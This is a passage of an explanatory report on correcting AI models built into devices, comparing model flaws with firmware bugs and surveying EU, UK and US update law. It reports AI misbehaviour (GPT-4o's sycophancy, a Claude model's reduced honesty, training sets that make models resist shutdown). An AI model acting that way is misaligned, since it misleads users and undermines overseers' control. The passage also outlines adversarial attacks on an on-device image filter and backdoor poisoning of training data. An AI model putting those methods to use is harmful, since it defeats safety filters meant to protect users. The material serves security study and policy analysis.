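Cheap household products may be a bigger problem than drones. A lamp or toy that responds to a few spoken commands can run a small model for years without ever connecting to anything. If its maker has left out an update mechanism to save money, the model will stay the same after it is sold. Usually the worst result is a lamp that responds wrongly to a command, and a replacement is cheap. Leaving out updates would matter far more in a smoke detector or a lock that recognises faces.

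### Copies of open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it even if users object. OpenAI did this when it moved its customers to GPT-5, and The Next Platform reports many complaints from people who had grown attached to the earlier model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

Developers cannot correct these models, but users can replace them. Someone who runs a copy on a laptop can switch to a new version in a few minutes, which the owner of an HC1 chip or an old Switch cannot do. For careful users, this is no worse than any other program without automatic updates. But users have to hear about the new version and decide it is worth the effort, and owners of home routers have not been good at either. A company that has built a product around one version may also hesitate, because a new model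 can answer differently and the company would have to retest everything.

Some users don't want the correction. A person who uses an AI model to write scam messages benefits if the model is easily talked out of refusing, and will keep that version for as long as it works. The owner of a hijacked camera, by contrast, gains nothing from its flaw and would presumably accept a patch that took no effort to install. A closer but still partial parallel is the Nintendo Switch owners who valued consoles with the faulty chip because they wanted to run unapproved software. With an open-weight model, anyone can get the flawed version later by copying the old file.

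This also makes the copies very hard to count. Download totals include repeat downloads and people who tried a model only once, and they miss copies that users passed on to each other. An internet scan can find servers that let anyone use an old model, but like the searches for old cameras and factory controllers, it misses machines that aren't exposed, such as a laptop behind a home router. Even a good count of exposed servers would therefore reveal little about the total, and it wouldn't show how many owners had seen a newer version and decided against it.

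Hardwiring can stop the user, as well as the developer, from updating a model. Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because anyone could obtain it, which let the company put it into silicon with little paperwork. The three research designs also use openly available models. Meta may be unable to change a copy of Llama on a hard disk, but the copy's owner can still replace it easily. If the same weights are wired into a chip, the owner has to buy another chip to replace them.

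## Does a flaw in a model behave like a flaw in firmware?

A flaw in a model resembles a flaw in firmware in that identical copies share it, so an attack that works on one product usually works on the rest. Most of the differences make the model's flaw harder to deal with. Engineers can rarely say which weights cause it, and retraining the model to remove it can make the model worse at something else.

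| | Firmware | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw sits | Often in a few lines of code | Usually in many weights at once |
| How people find it | Reading the code or testing the device | Almost entirely by testing |
| What a fix is | Changing those lines | Retraining, going back to an older version, or changing the model's instructions |
| How the maker tests the fix | Repeats the attack and checks the functions that depend on the changed code | Runs sample questions on every kind of task, and can still miss new faults |
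| Whether one flaw affects many products | Yes, wherever the same code runs | Yes, and sometimes different models too |

### Where the flaw sits

An engineer who reads the faulty routine in the Switch's boot ROM can see both the mistake and why the fix removes it. Nobody can read a model's weights like this. A language model uses all or many of the same weights for every word, whatever the topic, so a wrong drug dose isn't stored in any single weight. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its research on the inner workings of models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers therefore find most faults by running a model on many inputs and looking at the outputs. They also test firmware this way, but they can then confirm a suspicion by reading the code.

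Some faults in AI products are still ordinary bugs. If a camera's software passes pictures to the model upside down, a programmer can correct the software without changing the model's weights. Developers can sometimes trace other faults to the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of training examples about business skills made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which emerged after the model's release. Even with the cause known, Anthropic could not fix the model by deleting a line of code, because the examples had already changed the weights.

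### SafetyCore and pictures made to fool it

In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that recognises sensitive pictures. Google Messages uses it to blur nude images and show a warning. SafetyCore's model runs on the phone so that private pictures don't have to leave it. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model from a Google Pixel 6 and used the copy to make pictures that the filter gets wrong.

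To carry out the attack, someone who has the model's weights calculates which changes to a picture's pixels would increase the model's error, much as training calculates which changes to the weights would reduce it. SafetyCore's model takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. If a tiny change to each number moved the model's score by five millionths, and the effects added up, the score would move by about 0.75. A score above 0.5 appears to indicate explicit content, so this would be enough to change the model's classification, even though a person might see no difference in the picture.

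The researchers altered three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three. They write that the same method would get an explicit picture past the filter, but they chose not to show this for ethical reasons.

Local access mattered because the phone stores a copy of the weights, which an attacker needs to calculate the changes precisely. An attacker can also test as many pictures as they like without Google noticing. If the model ran on a server, outsiders would normally see only its answers, and Google could block an account that sent thousands of odd pictures. Encrypting the model file would have delayed the researchers but probably not stopped them, because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it, and someone with full control of the phone can copy the model then.

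Three pictures are enough to show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. The researchers also saved the pictures uncompressed. Compression would have removed some of the changes, so the attack may be less reliable in apps that compress what people send. All three researchers work at Skyld AI, which has a commercial interest in the security of such models. But the weakness is well known. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of models that run on devices, and about a third of the attack papers concerned inputs crafted to cause errors.

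Google has no fix for SafetyCore as simple as the one for the Switch. It could train the model to classify one altered picture correctly, but an attacker can keep generating others. Training on many altered pictures makes a model more resistant to them, but often somewhat less accurate. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no paper on defending models on devices against crafted inputs, partly because their review covered a narrow subject. Researchers have worked on such defences for models in general.

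An update could still help for a while, because pictures made to fool one version of a model may not fool the next. The attacker would then have to copy the new version and start again. If the weights can't change, a picture that fools the filter once will fool it for as long as the product is in use.

### Hidden triggers in training data

An attacker can also plant a flaw before a model is finished. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. One such flaw is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase appears in the input and act normally otherwise.

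*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, as researchers used to assume. That requirement would make large models very hard to attack. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

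Training on 250 poisoned documents taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the phrase, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor in the Contec monitor was a separate function that analysts could find in the firmware, whereas a backdoored model contains no such function. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary tests can miss the trigger phrase, since a tester would have to type it by chance.

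Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, which the team chose because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, they took finished models that refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a smaller set of examples. The models learned to comply when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the team did not test whether a trigger planted in web text still works after the safety training that companies normally do. When they continued training on clean text, a trigger that made the model switch to German gradually became less reliable.

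Updates may therefore have an advantage with models that they don't have with firmware. A programmer is unlikely to remove a firmware backdoor by accident, but a developer who keeps training a model on clean text might weaken a trigger without knowing it exists. Relying on this would be risky, because clean examples mixed with poisoned ones can have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists still answered in English. When the researchers added clean lists written for other users, the second model learned to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. Someone who screened the poisoned lists by training a model on them alone would have concluded that they were harmless.

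### Models that go out of date

A model can also become less accurate without changing. Its weights reflect the data its developer had when training it. If the world then changes, the model keeps giving the same answers, which may no longer be right. For example, the copy of Llama 3.1 wired into Taalas's HC1 chip has no information about anything that happened after the model's release unless the user provides it.

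A model can become outdated even if nobody attacks it, and firmware has no close equivalent. Code that opens a valve when a tank is full will be as correct in twenty years as it is today. The nearest case is probably an old medical device whose encryption was good when it was made but is now insecure. The encryption still works as its designers intended, but attackers have learned to break it.

How quickly a model loses accuracy depends on its task. A filter for nude pictures may stay accurate for years because human bodies don't change. A program that detects malware loses accuracy much faster because criminals write new malware to look different from the examples it was trained on. The device's owner may not notice the decline, and the maker may not either if the device never reports its results.

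*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) explains that an updated version of such a detector can be better overall and still miss malware that the old version caught. In its example, two updates have the same overall accuracy on ten samples. One gets a single sample wrong that the old model had right, while the other gets three such samples wrong but corrects more of the old model's mistakes. A user who needed one of those three samples classified correctly would find the second update worse, and the overall accuracy would not show this.

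### Side effects of retraining

Developers often correct a model by fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour they want. This can disturb other behaviour, because the model uses the same weights for many things.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and AI models and rewrote the models' answers to sound warmer, trying to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

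The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. To test whether any fine-tuning would have done this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better. Warmth itself therefore seems to have caused most of the extra errors, even though nobody had trained the models to get facts wrong.

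The researchers also ran two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen nothing wrong with the other four.

Anthropic's response to the dishonesty in Opus 4.7 may have had a side effect too. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left out the training component responsible when it made Opus 4.8. But that component also taught the model to resist hostile AI agents. A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, found the new model considerably more honest but somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The reviewer thinks the missing training is the likely reason. If so, Anthropic accepted weaker resistance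 to prompt injections in exchange for more honesty, which was probably a good trade for most users but not all.

Experts have trouble predicting these effects. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to produce 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but cause models to behave unexpectedly, such as by resisting shutdown. They showed 64 of the sets to machine-learning researchers, who in 63% of trials correctly identified a behaviour that the set would cause. Guessing would have given 50%. Experts would probably do better with everyday training data, because the searches favoured sets whose effects were hard to foresee. A leading AI model reached 86% on the same sets, so developers may be able to catch many side effects by having a model check the data before training.

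The side effects of fine-tuning can be good or bad. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned models with the two originals they came from and found shifts in safety-related behaviour in both directions. On copyright, the fine-tuned models were safer on average. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models to better reflect the views of the five demographic groups that each had represented worst. It found no statistically significant change across the other 58 groups in either model, but in one model the mismatch for one group of Chinese men aged 65 and over became about three and a half times as large, making them the model's worst-represented group.

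### Testing a new version

Firmware patches can also fail or break things, as D-Link's did. But a programmer who changes a USB routine leaves most of the other code alone and can focus testing on whatever depends on that routine. A model has no similar boundary around the effects of a change, so its developer should ideally test everything again.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted how many correct answers are lost when a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. In five updates, the new version gave wrong answers to between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. One of these updates, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (the version on the HC1 chip), lost 277 of 951 correct answers on that test. On a set of school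 mathematics problems, it lost 85 of 1,047, although the overall score rose by 4.8 points.

The MMLU-Pro figures exaggerate the problem. The old models answered only about 28% to 42% of the questions correctly, so some of the correct answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses, and the losses were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. A new version also contains many changes at once, and a narrow correction would presumably cause fewer losses. But a company that has built a product around a model can't assume that a version that is better overall will be better on every task it cares about.

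Sheng and Lu also tried keeping the old model and sending it the 10% of questions on which the new one seemed most likely to have got worse. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they report. In the other two, going back to the old model lost as many correct answers as it gained, or slightly more.

The strongest evidence that retraining can work well comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents had up to 48 hours to try methods, see their scores and improve them. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and an automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general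 abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, small enough to run on a good phone. So once somebody can measure a fault in such a model, training a better version may be cheap, and getting it onto the phones may be harder. But two of Chen and colleagues' three tests of general ability were ones on which most of the warm models had looked normal, so they can't rule out side effects like those Ibrahim and colleagues found. Their methods also require a good measure of the fault from the start. When the agents worked with only one test per fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

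### One model in many products

Every Android device with SafetyCore runs the same model, according to Guyomard and colleagues. Someone who copies the model from one phone can use it to prepare pictures that should fool the filter on all the others. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of devices that share a model, and routers that share firmware have much the same problem.

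With models, the problem can extend further. Two routers with entirely different code are unlikely to have the same bug, but Oesch and colleagues note that inputs crafted to attack one model often work on another trained separately for the same task. Bad training data can also spread a flaw across models. Ye and colleagues developed their training sets on a small model with 1.7 billion weights, and many of the sets caused the same unwanted behaviour in larger models and in models from other companies. Two makers who buy the same faulty data could therefore end up with the same fault, even if their models share no weights.

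Oesch and colleagues suggest giving different devices different models, so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the rest. Nobody has yet shown that this protects a large group of devices. It would also be expensive, because the maker would have to train, test and update each model separately. This seems unrealistic for a company that already struggles to maintain one model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

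OpenAI removed a serious fault from ChatGPT within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April, and everyone had it by Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

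The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It believes the fault came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

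OpenAI went back to a version it already knew, so it did not have to find the fault in the weights or train it away. This is the safest kind of correction for a model because it avoids the side effects of new training, but it works only if a good earlier version exists and the maker controls the copies in use.

Suppose the same fault had been in an assistant that runs on phones and can receive updates. This is quite plausible, since Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that became more sycophantic when Ibrahim and colleagues trained them to be warm. The maker would probably notice the fault later than OpenAI did, because conversations stay on the phone and the maker would have to rely on complaints. It could then send out new instructions, which are short. Restoring the old weights would require downloading about 4 gigabytes for a compressed model of that size. Many phones would get the old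 weights within days, but others would be switched off or short of space. Some owners might refuse the change, since OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version.

If the model were wired into a chip in the phone, nobody could restore the old weights. The maker could still change the instructions if the phone stored them in ordinary memory and had a working update channel. That would be worth doing, because OpenAI's change to the instructions on the Sunday night was meant to relieve much of the problem quickly. But OpenAI then replaced the model too. Replacing a hardwired model would require a new chip, which would take about two months to make at Taalas's pace. Somebody would then have to fit the chip into every phone or persuade the owners to buy new phones.

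The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer can't roll back an open-weight model after release, although withdrawing the download can slow its spread.

### Is a model that never changes easier to trust?

OpenAI used the same update channel to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and to remove it. People who were happy with GPT-4o on 23 April had a worse product two days later without having asked for a change. A frozen model would have spared them this, so some engineers might reasonably prefer one.

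There is a good case for freezing a model. If the weights and the surrounding software stay the same, a hospital that has tested a diagnostic model on 10,000 scans can keep relying on those results for similar scans. Staff can learn which cases it handles badly and check those themselves. Sheng and Lu's figures support this case because they show how much can change in an update that looks like an improvement. Unauthorized people can also install updates, as happened at the Polish wind farms.

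But a stable model keeps whatever flaws it had when it was frozen. OpenAI's April update did well in the company's tests. If OpenAI had frozen the model because of those results, its sycophancy would have been predictable but permanent. Testing also covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Even with unlimited time, a tester would be unlikely to type a secret trigger phrase, or to try the particular changes to 150,528 colour values that make a harmless picture look explicit.

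Attackers also benefit from predictability, because they can study a frozen model for years and whatever they learn stays useful. But the hospital's test results gradually become less useful if it buys a new scanner or its patients change, because the 10,000 test scans no longer resemble the ones the model is given.

The argument for stability is therefore strongest when the task changes little, nobody is trying to fool the model, and the tests cover most of the inputs it will receive. A model that detects unusual vibrations in one type of pump might meet these conditions, but a spam filter would not.

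Even for the pump, the argument supports leaving the model alone, but not making it impossible to change. A maker can keep the same weights for ten years and still have a way to replace them in an emergency. The main reasons to leave out the update channel are that attackers might use it or that it costs too much. Leaving it out may be sensible for a voice-controlled lamp, but it is much harder to justify for a diagnostic model, where a fault discovered in the third year could affect every later patient.

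## What do laws on updates require, and do they cover AI models?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is probably the broadest law on updates. It will require manufacturers to handle security flaws in nearly all connected products for years after selling them. It covers AI models inside those products, but probably only for faults that an attacker can exploit. If a model gives wrong outputs for other reasons, other laws may require a correction, but for some products no law does.

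### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to hardware and software whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network. A USB cable or Bluetooth link counts as such a connection. The Act therefore covers routers, factory controllers, phone apps and talking toys, as well as chips that one company sells to another.

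Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, explains that software running only on a company's servers is usually outside the Act. Taalas's online chatbot would be outside it, but the company's cards would be covered if Taalas sold them in Europe. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that national authorities will probably use it to interpret the Act consistently.

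The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which each have their own rules. It also excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and those specifically designed to process classified information.

For everything else, the manufacturer's main duties on updates are to:

- design the product so that security updates can fix its vulnerabilities, and in consumer products normally install them automatically unless the user opts out;
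- set a support period and tell buyers the month and year in which it ends;
- issue security updates without delay during that period, normally free of charge;
- keep each update available for ten years after issuing it, or until support ends if that is later.

An update issued in the fourth year of a five-year support period would thus stay available until the fourteenth year. This would help anyone who buys an old router second-hand, but only with flaws that the maker fixed during the support period.

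These duties cover most of the steps at which a correction can fail, but not the owner's decision to install it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), written by Commission staff and not an official position, confirm that a maker is not responsible if a user doesn't install an update. Industrial products generally don't have to update automatically, because that could interrupt a plant's operations.

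The support period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Under the Act's preamble, products that people often use for longer, such as routers, operating systems and industrial controllers, should get longer support. Read literally, this would oblige controller makers such as Siemens and Rockwell to write patches for decades.

According to the European Commission's staff, manufacturers don't have to support a product for as long as it is expected to be used, and they may also consider how long competitors support similar products. If every router manufacturer chose five years, each could justify that choice by citing the others, even if routers are typically used for longer. The Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product only if data from national authorities suggest that support periods are inadequate.

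One rule that could matter a good deal for AI models says that a software maker may stop fixing an old version if users can move to the newest one without paying for it or for new hardware. If a camera's memory is too small for a newer AI model, the camera's maker would have to keep handling vulnerabilities in the old model until the camera's support ended.

When a company closes, the Act requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but doesn't require anyone to take over the patching. The preamble suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends. Source code might not be enough for an AI model, since whoever took over would also need the weights and suitable training data.

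### What applies now, and what starts in December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, both go through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a flaw that can be neither corrected nor mitigated would never trigger that deadline.

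The Act's duty to report continues after the support period ends and covers products already sold. A company that stopped supporting a router in 2010 must therefore report any attack on the router that it learns of, but it does not have to fix the router.

The duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's discovery alone doesn't trigger it. Kaiser's October 2026 disclosure of the flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software did not by itself oblige Broadcom or the router makers to report anything.

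Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, and some of them might have prevented that case. A maker that has fixed a vulnerability must publish a description of it, and may delay doing so only to give users time to install the patch. A router maker must also handle flaws in the chip software it buys from others, even if the supplier doesn't help.

Products that a maker placed on the market before that date come under these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. For hardware, the date applies to each unit rather than to the design, so a camera designed in 2024 but first supplied in 2028 must comply. Orrick explains that a maker places software on the market only once, when it first supplies the program, and that later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements. People could therefore keep downloading a program first released in November 2027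 for years without its maker owing them patches under the Act.

An update that only reduces a security risk is not a substantial modification, but one that adds a risk the maker hadn't foreseen can be. Retraining a model to fix one fault might add such a risk, as it seems to have done with Claude Opus 4.8. Correcting the model in an old product could therefore bring the product under the Act, so the maker might prefer to leave the model alone. Section 524B gives makers of old medical devices a similar incentive. The Commission's guidance weakens the incentive in Europe. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a modification doesn't oblige the maker to bring an entire older product into compliance.

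A manufacturer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On a plain reading of the Act's final provisions, the article on fines takes effect only in December 2027. If so, these fines have not applied to the reporting duty in its first months.

There is little evidence on compliance because the main duties haven't begun and makers report to the authorities in confidence. cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an unofficial guide, says that smaller firms struggle most with the risk assessment and the list of software components, but it offers a tool for this work, which may bias its account. The Belgian routers, still unpatched in mid-October 2026, are a discouraging sign, although the Act didn't yet require their makers to provide a patch.

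### Can a maker still sell a product that cannot be updated?

The Act has no general exemption for such products, but it doesn't ban them. Its requirement that updates can fix vulnerabilities holds only "where applicable", based on the maker's own assessment of the security risks. A maker that concludes the requirement doesn't fit its product must justify this in the technical documents that authorities can demand. It must also deal with any remaining risk in another way, such as by restricting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

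A company selling a hardwired model would probably have difficulty making this argument. The preamble's example is a product that must follow an old technical standard to work with other equipment, whereas using mask ROM is the maker's own choice. Orrick reports that makers must judge the risk against a regulatory threshold, not against their own costs or commercial strategy, and that they may have to change the design if no other measure is adequate. An authority is therefore unlikely to accept the cost of an update channel as a reason for leaving it out.

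The guidance gives more leeway to complex, long-lived systems with some features that are hard to modify. The Act still covers them, but a maker can comply by documenting the constraint and using compensating controls. This approach suits a factory controller behind a firewall better than a child's toy.

The "where applicable" exception belongs to the requirements for the product itself. But a second set of requirements covers how the maker handles vulnerabilities after the sale, and the Commission's staff state that makers must meet all of them throughout the support period. One of these is to provide a way to distribute updates securely, which makes little sense for a product that can't accept updates.

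The staff ease the problem by reading the duty to remedy vulnerabilities broadly, so that a remedy can be a workaround, a change to the user manual or advice to switch off the affected feature. They give the example of an office printer whose maker left a debugging connection enabled. To exploit it, an attacker would have to break a seal, take the printer apart and solder wires to its circuit board. The maker may document the flaw and advise its customers instead of issuing a patch.

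If no remedy is adequate, the maker may have to withdraw the product from sale or recall it from its owners. The European Commission's staff expect this only in exceptional cases, where a vulnerability carries a very significant risk, particularly in hardware. Recalling a chip soldered into millions of phones would cost far more than Medtronic's replacement of its insulin pumps, so authorities may well hesitate to demand it.

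If the Act had applied in 2018, it would have done more for future buyers of the Nintendo Switch than for existing owners. A maker must ensure that each unit it places on the market has no known exploitable vulnerability. Nintendo could have argued that the flaw was not exploitable in practice because an attacker needs physical access to the console. The staff accept a similar argument for a phone that can be broken into only by tampering with it using a laser, but the Switch attack needed only a USB connection. If the argument had failed, Nintendo would have had to stop supplying the flawed consoles in Europe. Shops could still have sold those already in stock, and the flaw would have remained in consoles already sold.

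The Act exempts spare parts that are identical to the components they replace. A new chip with the same hardwired weights would qualify, but one with corrected weights would not, because, according to Orrick, a non-identical part is a product in its own right. A maker would therefore have less paperwork if it replaced a broken chip with another copy of a faulty model than with a corrected one.

### Rules in Britain, for vehicles and in the United States

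Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of connected consumer products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it lets them choose that period. Disclosure may help buyers compare products, but it does less to reduce the harm that hijacked devices do to other people.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars because the EU approves them under separate rules, which draw on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing software updates. The carmaker must check which vehicles an update suits and protect the update from tampering. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The regulation governs how carmakers update cars but does not require them to patch any particular flaw.

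The US government has put a duty on some owners of unsupported devices. On 5 February 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices", according to Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026). Here the term means equipment at the boundary of a network, such as firewalls and routers, and does not refer to edge AI models. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that agencies had to move unsupported software to supported versions immediately, list their unsupported devices by 5 May 2026, and remove the vulnerable ones under deadlines spread over 24 months. State-backed attackers use such devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data, according to an FBI fact sheet issued with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

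The order, BOD 26-02, covers equipment that the European Act mostly leaves in place, because it applies regardless of when a device was made or whether its maker still exists. But it works because a government can give orders to its own agencies, and nobody has similar authority over households with old routers. Private companies could follow the same policy voluntarily, although CISA's list of devices that have lost or will soon lose support is not public.

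### When is a model's error a vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. For the vulnerability to be "exploitable", an adversary must be able to use it under practical conditions. These definitions don't mention AI, but the preamble gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities" when it discusses high-risk AI systems. Applied to the faults that researchers have found in models, the definitions give roughly these answers:

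| Fault | Is it a vulnerability? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures fool a filter | Probably | The preamble names adversarial attacks |
| A hidden phrase makes the model misbehave | Probably | The preamble names data poisoning |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in a document | Probably | An attacker can use this to change its behaviour |
| A malware detector misses new malware | Arguable | Criminals benefit, but the detector works as designed |
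| The model flatters users or gives wrong advice | Probably not | The harm needs no attacker |
| A diagnostic model gets worse because the hospital bought a new scanner | Probably not | The harm needs no attacker |

No court has tested these readings of the text. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

Adversarial attacks can fool many image models with altered pictures, and engineers know this before they sell the product. If this weakness always counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, makers could hardly sell a camera with such a model in it. Authorities will presumably have to consider how much harm a successful attack would do. They have room to do so because the law's requirement to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities also depends on the maker's risk assessment. For example, a door lock that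 opens for a stranger's altered photograph should not be on sale, but a filter that blurs a harmless picture is only a nuisance.

The Act also doesn't require a patch for every vulnerability discovered later. Google could respond to the attack on SafetyCore with a model that is harder to fool but not immune. A maker that can't change its model would have to find another remedy, such as letting users switch the filter off.

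The Cyber Resilience Act might not cover a file of model weights published on its own, because the Act defines software as "computer code". The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft of the July guidance, describes code as instructions that a computer carries out directly or after translation. A file of weights contains numbers and no instructions. This hardly matters for a model built into a camera, because the camera's maker is responsible for the whole product and all its components.

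Even if weights count as software, the Act would not cover every open-weight model, because it exempts free and open-source software whose developer doesn't make money from it, directly or through related services. Whether the exemption applies depends on the model, since some open-weight licences are too restrictive to qualify as open source and some developers earn money from their models. When a model is exempt, the company that builds it into a product must handle its vulnerabilities. If that company finds one, it must tell the developer and share any fix it has made, but the developer doesn't have to act on the information.

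### The AI Act and the FDA's change plans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the provider has reason to believe that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements, whether or not an attacker is involved. The requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, so a diagnostic model that became unreliable on a new scanner could trigger this duty. The option to disable a system is useful for a hardwired model, which a maker may be able to switch off even though it can't change the weights.

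A high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and its maker documents this. It must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

An AI model in a physical product is generally high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product and the model is either a safety component or the product itself. The duties for such systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, they do not yet apply to a medical device or a toy.

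The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. These rules let the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could comply only by taking down the official download.

In the United States, a maker that retrains a model in a medical device may need a new FDA review, which takes time and money. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a model on data from more hospitals and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests. The AI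 Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning in use.

A change plan is optional, and it allows corrections without requiring them. It covers only the kinds of change that the maker foresaw, so fixing an unexpected fault may still require a new review. The plan is of no use for a model whose weights nobody can change.

### A toy, an infusion pump and a military drone

Suppose that makers sell a talking toy, an infusion pump and a military drone after the Acts' main duties have begun. Each product carries a model that nobody can correct, and someone discovers a serious fault three years after the sale.

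| | Talking toy | Infusion pump | Military drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies if the toy can connect to anything | Does not apply | Does not apply if the drone is exclusively for defence |
| EU AI Act | Stricter duties only if the model is high-risk | Probably high-risk | Does not apply if the drone is exclusively military |
| Other main rules | Toy and general product safety law | Medical device law | The purchase contract |
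| Likely response to a serious fault | Workaround or recall | Switching off the model or replacing the pump | Whatever the armed forces decide |

An internet-connected toy that speaks is an "important" product under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it has to go through a stricter assessment before sale. If the toy couldn't be updated, its maker would have to justify that, which would probably be hard. If the maker succeeded, and somebody later found that a stranger could make the toy ignore its safety rules over Bluetooth, the fault would count as a vulnerability under the Act. The maker might tell parents to turn Bluetooth off. If that didn't work, it might have to recall the toy.

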